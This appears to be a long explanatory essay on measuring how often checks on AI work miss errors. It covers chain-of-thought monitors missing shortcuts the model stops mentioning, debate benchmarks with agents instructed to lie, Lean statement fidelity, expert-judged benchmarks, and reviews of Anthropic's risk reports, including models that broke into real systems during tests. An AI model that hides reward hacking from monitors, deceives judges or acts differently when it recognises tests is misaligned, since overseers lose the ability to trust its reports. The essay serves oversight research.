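The detection rate of a monitor that catches exactly the shortcuts the model mentions would have fallen from 89% to 64%. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned 80 of those, down from 89, so anyone who looked only at its reasoning would have seen an improvement, even though the number it didn't mention had risen from 11 to 46.

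The number of detections is the number of faults multiplied by the detection rate, so a drop in either can lower it. Google could tell which had fallen because it also had the solutions as evidence. In a comparable run where the training signal was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts were about as frequent at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

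This small run wasn't part of any production model, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. The 36.4% may also be too low, because the count would omit any shortcut that left no sign in either the reasoning or the solution.

### Does arguing for the truth pay?

Measuring *f* on an author's ordinary mistakes doesn't show how a check copes with an author that is trying to mislead it. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure of this for AI judges, the *agent score difference*. An AI agent first argues for the true answer to a question, and the judge gives a probability *p*<sub>true</sub> that this answer is right. In a separate run, the agent argues for a false answer, and the judge gives a probability *p*<sub>false</sub> that the false answer is right. The measure is

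log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>.

If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the false answer 0.6, the difference in log probabilities is 0.29 with natural logarithms, or 0.42 bits. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from different runs. A positive difference means that an agent rewarded for persuading the judge does better on average by telling the truth.

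The formula for the agent score difference is close to the earlier one for weight of evidence. If the judge accepted answers with probabilities *p*<sub>true</sub> and *p*<sub>false</sub>, then *p*<sub>true</sub> would be *t*, and *p*<sub>false</sub> would be *f* for an author that argues as well as it can for a wrong answer. The agent score difference would then be the weight of evidence of an acceptance.

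Most earlier experiments measured the judge's accuracy instead. Sudhir and colleagues use an imaginary procedure called OpenTrust to show why this is misleading. In OpenTrust, the agent chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would also have been more than 90% accurate. But a judge that believes everything provides no oversight, and its agent score difference is zero because a lie would earn the same reward as the truth.

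They tested several procedures on 100 primary-school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the agents were stronger models, some of which had a calculator. For the experiments they used a version of the measure based on squared errors, which avoids infinite values. By their formula, it simplifies to 2 × (*p*<sub>true</sub> − *p*<sub>false</sub>), twice the equivalent of Youden's J. Halving their results gives:

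| What the judge sees | *p*<sub>true</sub> − *p*<sub>false</sub> |
|---|---|
| The question only | 0.62 |
| One agent's argument | 0.61 |
| One agent's answers to the judge's questions | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| A debate between two agents on opposite sides | 0.68 to 0.71 |

Letting the judge question a single agent made lying much more effective. Debate scored best, and its score rose with the debaters' persuasiveness, although the comparison covered only five kinds of agent. The number of turns made no significant difference.

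Most of the score for debate came from what the judge already knew. The judge scored 0.62 without hearing any argument, and debate added less than 0.1. On problems that are too hard for the judge, the score without debate would be close to zero, and this experiment is little evidence of how much debate would add.

Sudhir and colleagues point out other limits. The agents lied because they were instructed to, and a model with its own reasons to mislead might do it differently. The measure also requires questions with known answers. Finally, it is an average, but a single piece of vulnerable code that gets through might be enough for a catastrophe. They suggest looking at the worst scores as well, but leave that to future work.

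Relying on the average is also a problem in training. Suppose telling the truth earns more reward on 90% of questions and lying earns more on the other 10%. Honesty may still earn well above what lying does on average, but an agent that can distinguish the two kinds of question will get the most reward by lying on the 10%. A similar problem arises when an author's mistakes are concentrated where reviewers don't look.

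### What a failed attempt to fool a check shows

People often test a check by asking someone to get wrong work past it. A success shows that the check misses the error in that piece of work, but a failure is harder to interpret because someone else might have succeeded.

If an attacker makes 300 independent attempts and all fail, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of this attacker's attempts would pass. A pass rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 successes in 10,000 attempts. The bound doesn't apply to a more capable attacker, or to the same attacker with a copy of the tests.

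Attempts are rarely independent, though. An attacker who learns from failures is in effect making one long attempt, so it makes more sense to count attackers. If ten separate teams each spend a week on a check and none succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the share of such teams that would succeed is 26%, even if they made hundreds of attempts between them.

Turan and colleagues measure the soundness of their image classifiers as the share of images on which the misleading program fails to produce a wrong label, including those where the classifier declines to answer. This measures soundness against one trained opponent, whereas soundness in an interactive proof covers every possible opponent. Inferring the second from the first requires the untestable assumption mentioned earlier about how strong the misleading program is.

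A useful report of a failed attack would include the attacker's ability, what it knew about the check, what feedback it received, and how many attempts it made or hours it worked. When attacks succeed, the effort needed for the first success is more informative than the fact that the check failed. A company could compare that effort with the effort its author will be able to make. Training may involve millions of attempts with feedback on each, far more than most human testers make.

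When the attackers are AIs, the result also depends on how hard they tried to evade the check. The monitor in Chen and colleagues' experiment classed 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and none of these became the reported solution to any of the ten problems. But Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the result is weak evidence about agents that do try hard.

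## What can be measured when there is no reliable answer key?

Every error rate so far came from comparing a check's verdicts with something more trustworthy, such as a larger test suite or a list of planted errors. Sometimes nothing more trustworthy is available. For example, only a few people may understand a new theorem, and experts may disagree about whether an argument for the safety of an AI model is sound.

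### What Lean does not check

For machine-checked proofs, *f* is close to zero because Lean, apart from rare bugs, accepts a proof only if the formal statement follows. But *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that Lean's core program checks only proofs, not statements, so even a perfect proof may be of a statement that doesn't express the intended claim.

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, use these results to distinguish three layers of verification:

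- whether the proof establishes the formal statement, which Lean checks
- whether the formal statement, with all its definitions, expresses the original question
- whether the result is new and important.

An expert who trusts Lean has to read only the statements, which take up 55.6 KB, about 1/380 as much as the 20.6 MB of proofs. But the statements rely on 218 definitions that OpenAI's system wrote, instead of the ones in Lean's standard library, which many people have examined. The expert has to compare each new definition with the usual meaning of the term. One result needs only three of these definitions, while the statements about spherical codes need 60. The project's records list the review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that no human expert made these comparisons, although someone may have read the statements without recording it.

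One of the ten results led to a dispute. Connes's rigidity conjecture is that, for certain infinite groups, an algebra built from the group determines the group. OpenAI's counterexample is two different groups with the same algebra. Within a day, a critique claimed that the groups don't satisfy one of the conjecture's conditions. Its abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon, adds that Lean accepts a formal version of its objections too. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted the critique, other people found an apparent mistake in it, and its text looked machine-written. Four weeks later, the dispute was still unresolved.

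Lean narrows this dispute more than Kallel and El Louadi suggest. They report that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. Lean would therefore have rejected the proof if the constructed groups didn't satisfy the condition. Barring another bug, Lean can accept both sides' work only if the two sides describe different groups or use different definitions.

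An expert still has to judge the other definitions in the statement. For example, the formal version of a second condition, property (T), considers only spaces up to a certain size. This is probably harmless, because a counterexample in a larger space would contain a smaller one that the definition does cover, but seeing that takes some knowledge of the subject.

Careful people can overlook such differences. In the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack balls, one statement limits the density of a packing within radius *r* to π/√18 + *c*/*r*. A reader later noticed that it allows a different constant *c* for each packing, although the intended statement needs one constant for all of them. The weaker version still implies the conjecture in its usual form, because *c*/*r* shrinks to zero for each packing as *r* grows. However, Lean or any similar program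 would accept either version without a warning.

A certificate also covers only the statement it proves. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, along with a Lean proof of one counterexample. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers make further claims, such as that there are infinitely many counterexamples. The Lean proof doesn't verify those claims.

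Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can settle, even in principle, whether a formal statement has the right meaning. To compare it with the original question mechanically, someone would first have to write the question in formal terms, and the same doubt would apply to that version. The argument shows that a formal proof can't settle the matter, but not that only a human can, because an AI model can read the question and the formal statement side by side, as a person would. The model would be an ordinary fallible check, and somebody would have to measure its *t* and *f*.

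### How often are formal statements wrong?

The simplest way to estimate the error rate of formal statements is to have experts read a sample. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system that translates mathematical texts into Lean, reports that an expert compared the statements taken from textbooks with the originals and found nothing to correct. The paper doesn't rely on AI models for this step, because a model that reviews statements may miss the same errors as the model that wrote them. Textbook statements are probably easier to translate than new research, though, so the error rate for new research may be different.

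Ten results are too few to give a useful error rate. If all ten of OpenAI's statements are faithful, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate for statements like these is still 26%. If one is unfaithful, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 45%.

When mistakes make formal statements easier to prove, the error rate is higher among the proved statements than among all statements. Suppose 2% of formal statements of open problems contain such a mistake, and an AI system proves half of those but only 5% of the faithful ones. Of every 1,000 statements, it proves 10 flawed ones and 49 faithful ones, so 17% of the proved statements are flawed. A sample drawn before anyone attempts the proofs would miss this effect, so it is safer to audit the statements that the system proved.

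Reviewers could be tested by planting errors in correct statements, such as swapped quantifiers, a dropped hypothesis or a narrowed definition, and counting how many they catch. Kallel and El Louadi list six kinds of mismatch that could serve as a starting point, though they haven't yet applied the list to a large collection. Two teams could also formalise the same question independently, then try to prove in Lean that their statements are equivalent. If Lean accepts a proof that they are not equivalent, at least one is wrong. Even if they are equivalent, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

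Translation can also cause false rejections. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and checks them. Experts judged 56 of 137 proofs to be fully correct, but the system marked 11 of these as wrong and 4 as incomplete, for a *t* of 73%. It seldom accepted a wrong or incomplete proof. The experts separately judged whether each translation was faithful, which matters because a mistranslated step can receive the right verdict by accident. *FaithSieve* (2026), another system for evaluating proofs, therefore treats a result from Lean as strong evidence only if the formal statement matches the right step of the original proof and has the same meaning.

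Expert time limits all of this. If the specialists in a field can spare 100 days a year and an audit takes five, they can audit 20 statements a year, no matter how many an AI system proves. Kallel and El Louadi contrast the August results with OpenAI's May counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Five mathematicians rewrote that counterexample in readable form and published it on the day of the announcement. Two cases from one company can't show that expert attention explains the difference between them. Using library definitions wherever they exist would clearly reduce the experts' work.

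### When experts are the answer key

An expert who reads a formal statement has a definite question to answer, but when an expert judges a research proposal, other people's opinions may be the only thing to compare the verdict with.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. A model gets the pair right if it prefers the proposal that researcher scored higher.

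Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, got 60% right. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would get 77%, based on the scores of people who hadn't discussed the proposals with the researcher in question. The figure was 83% on the 50 pairs where another such researcher had scored both proposals.

The 60% may be mostly luck. Guessing on 92 pairs gives a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, which is some evidence of real ability. It also improved with more effort when it scored one proposal at a time, from 46% to 58%, and no other model improved in both formats.

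The human figure also needs qualifying, because it covers only the researchers' most confident judgements after they had discussed the proposals. Before the discussions, and without the filter for confidence, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. The models worked singly, with no discussion.

Some of the disagreement reflects different criteria. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched the experts on only about a quarter of the other 18. The researchers were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models received the same instructions but often focused on this anyway.

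Even perfect agreement with experts wouldn't show that a model detects errors. Suppose each expert independently picks the better proposal with probability *a*. Two experts then agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

This is 77% when *a* is about 87%, so a model that always picked the better proposal would match the labels only 87% of the time. It is also 77% when *a* is about 13%, and agreement can't distinguish the two cases. Latent-class models have the same problem. If the experts share a misconception, their agreement is even weaker evidence that they are right, and a model that avoids the misconception scores lower as a result.

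Preferring one proposal to another is also different from accepting or rejecting a proposal. Both may be free of errors, so the score cannot be used to calculate *t* or *f* for finished research. SoundnessBench, which Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built from 1,099 real research proposals, comes closer to a verdict because the question is whether the proposed method is sound. Its answer key is still opinion, however, because the labels come from reviewers' comments, with separate expert judgements for 327 of the proposals.

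When experiments can settle a question, their results make a better answer key. *TasteVal* (2026) scores models' judgement about experiments by how well their choices work out, and the best model beat the human experts. TasteVal and TASTE test different skills, but the contrast is a reason not to read a low TASTE score as poor judgement in general.

### Mistakes that survive review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why missing answer keys could be dangerous in AI safety. They consider a plan in which AI agents research whether the next, more capable model is safe, ending with an estimate of the probability that it is secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

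They argue that if people reward research that looks correct to them during training, the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones people don't notice. For example, suppose an agent makes 50 obvious mistakes and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones. The reviewers' error recall is 50%. If training removes each kind of mistake at the rate reviewers catch it, 5 obvious and 45 subtle ones remain, and recall drops to 18%.

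In this example, training still reduces the number of mistakes that get past the reviewers from 50 to 41. For research to become less reliable overall, something else has to happen too, such as agents learning new mistakes that look convincing or producing so much research that reviewers have less time for each paper. Bowkis and colleagues expect both, and they also expect agents to make mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for.

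Their other main concern is how people add up the evidence. Suppose ten papers each find a result that is twice as likely if the new model is safe. If the papers are independent, they provide ten bits of evidence. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten is false, in which case an unsafe model would produce the same results as a safe one. The combined likelihood ratio is then

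1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,024) ≈ 9.9,

or 3.3 bits. If the chance that the model is unsafe was 10% to begin with, treating the papers as independent lowers it to 0.01%, while the correct figure is 1.1%. Every paper could be right about its own experiment and the total would still be too optimistic by a factor of 100. This is the shared blind spot again, with papers in place of checks, and it is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of unsafe models on which to count the failures.

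Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Carlsmith argues that much of the empirical work can be evaluated like ordinary science, which people have long experience judging. The easiest to evaluate are what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" tasks, where success is a measurable score. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) gives resistance to jailbreaks as an example and suggests that people could delegate such tasks even to AIs they don't fully trust. The experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, supports this view. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, but Carlsmith hopes that empirical progress will help with it.

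The two sides agree that some tasks are easy to check, but disagree about how much of the important work is. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a routine test for bad behaviour involves judgement about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results. Someone then has to decide what an experiment on today's model implies about a stronger one. frmsaul also leaves that decision to human researchers, along with the choice of which scores are worth improving.

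Mistakes also tend to do less harm in ordinary science. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an "aether", and later experiments corrected the error. If a safety assessment is wrong in the same way, the correction may come only after a dangerous model is in use. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that this is less of a worry for today's models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to spot. Carlsmith's approach is therefore strongest now, while mistakes still do fairly little harm, and there is weaker evidence that it will keep working.

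### A safety assessment with an unknown error rate

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its models. METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. It considered the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

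Likelihood ratios show how someone can reasonably agree with a conclusion while doubting the method. Suppose an assessment would report a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. With these rates, a report of low risk provides only 0.25 bits of evidence that the risk is low. Someone who already had good reason to think the risk was low would still think so, but the assessment would have added almost nothing. In Mayo's terms, the claim would not have passed a severe test.

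Measuring the real rates would require applying the same methods to models known to be dangerous. The closest substitute is a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with adversarially designed training as one of four arguments that the company's models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. The others are Anthropic's experience with earlier models, the way it trained the new ones and the results of its alignment tests. These arguments aren't independent. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If so, this would weaken the test results directly, and probably the lessons from earlier models too.

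METR's reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that kind of risk. More access can therefore lead to more specific disagreement, although the two reviews covered different questions.

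A few known cases can serve as a partial answer key. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million records flagged 9.2 million for an AI model to read. This search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

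Finding four out of four is encouraging, but it shows with 95% confidence only that the search's recall is above 47%. Even that assumes the four are typical of serious incidents. They all happened in tests built by the same outside company, and Anthropic knew about them because earlier searches had found them, so they may be easier to find than any that remain.

### Borrowing an error rate from tasks with known answers

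When there is no answer key, the main approach is to measure a check on other tasks, where someone more capable than the checker knows the answer. Suppose a non-expert, perhaps with an AI assistant, judges solutions to chemistry problems. A chemist knows which solutions are wrong, so researchers can measure the non-expert's *t* and *f*. They hope that the same method of checking will work about as well when even the chemist doesn't know the answer.

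*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects tasks for this purpose in five datasets. One has 191 difficult science questions, each with a correct solution and a flawed one. Experts, most with PhDs, revised the flawed solutions so that non-experts would be likely to believe them, even with internet access. Another dataset has 648 programs, half with a bug that an early version of GPT-4 had missed. Others cover subjects such as surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language that few people know.

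The datasets also record what is wrong with each flawed solution, so researchers can see whether a judge rejected it for its actual flaw or for a mistaken reason. A judge who rejects flawed solutions for mistaken reasons may have a good *f* on the test but a poor one elsewhere.

The stronger party is not always reliable, though. One dataset has 319 medical questions, each with five possible answers. Practising clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes per question and could look things up, but each matched the answer key only 51% to 59% of the time. Four fifths of the questions were chosen because GPT-4's answer differed from the key, and this way of choosing also picks out questions where the key is wrong. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 questions on which neither of two clinicians agreed with the key. In AI-written arguments about surgery, at least one of two reviewers objected to 1,077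 sentences, but both objected to only 598 of them.

Partway through the test, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the AI did badly on these questions. One clinician's agreement with the key then rose from 46% to 58%, while the others' barely changed. An error rate from such a test may therefore depend on what the judge believes about the AI.

Bowkis and colleagues set out what has to hold when people train an AI on an easier task in the hope that it will do well on a harder one. Performance on the two tasks must go together, and this must remain true when the AI moves from training to real use. Similar conditions apply to a borrowed error rate:

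- The real work contains the same kinds of mistake as the test tasks, in proportions that somebody can estimate.
- The check catches each kind equally often in both settings. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this fails when the real author is much stronger than the author of the test solutions.
- The author tries equally hard to get wrong work accepted in both settings, and doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

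The first condition puts a limit on how much evidence a test can provide. Suppose a share *u* of the author's real mistakes are of kinds that the test tasks don't include, and the check performs as measured on the rest. The real *f* is then somewhere between

(1 − *u*) × *f*<sub>test</sub> and (1 − *u*) × *f*<sub>test</sub> + *u*.

If check B has an *f* of 1% on the test and *u* is 5%, the real *f* could be almost 6%. An acceptance would then carry 3.3 bits of evidence instead of 5.9. More test tasks of the same kinds wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the mistakes the test leaves out.

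Researchers can test part of this by measuring a method of checking in medicine and law, using the result to predict its error rate in programming, and comparing the prediction with the answer key. They can also widen the gap between judge and author step by step and measure how quickly *f* rises. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data ends, so that people know the outcome but the training data doesn't contain it. They also propose having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them.

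Such experiments would show how much an error rate usually shifts from one field or author to another. If *f* stayed between 1% and 3% across many fields and authors, using it for a similar new task would be reasonable. If it ranged from 1% to 40%, the average would be a poor guide. Neither result would establish the error rate for an author more capable than the experts who wrote the answer keys, because the experiments only include tasks that some human could solve.
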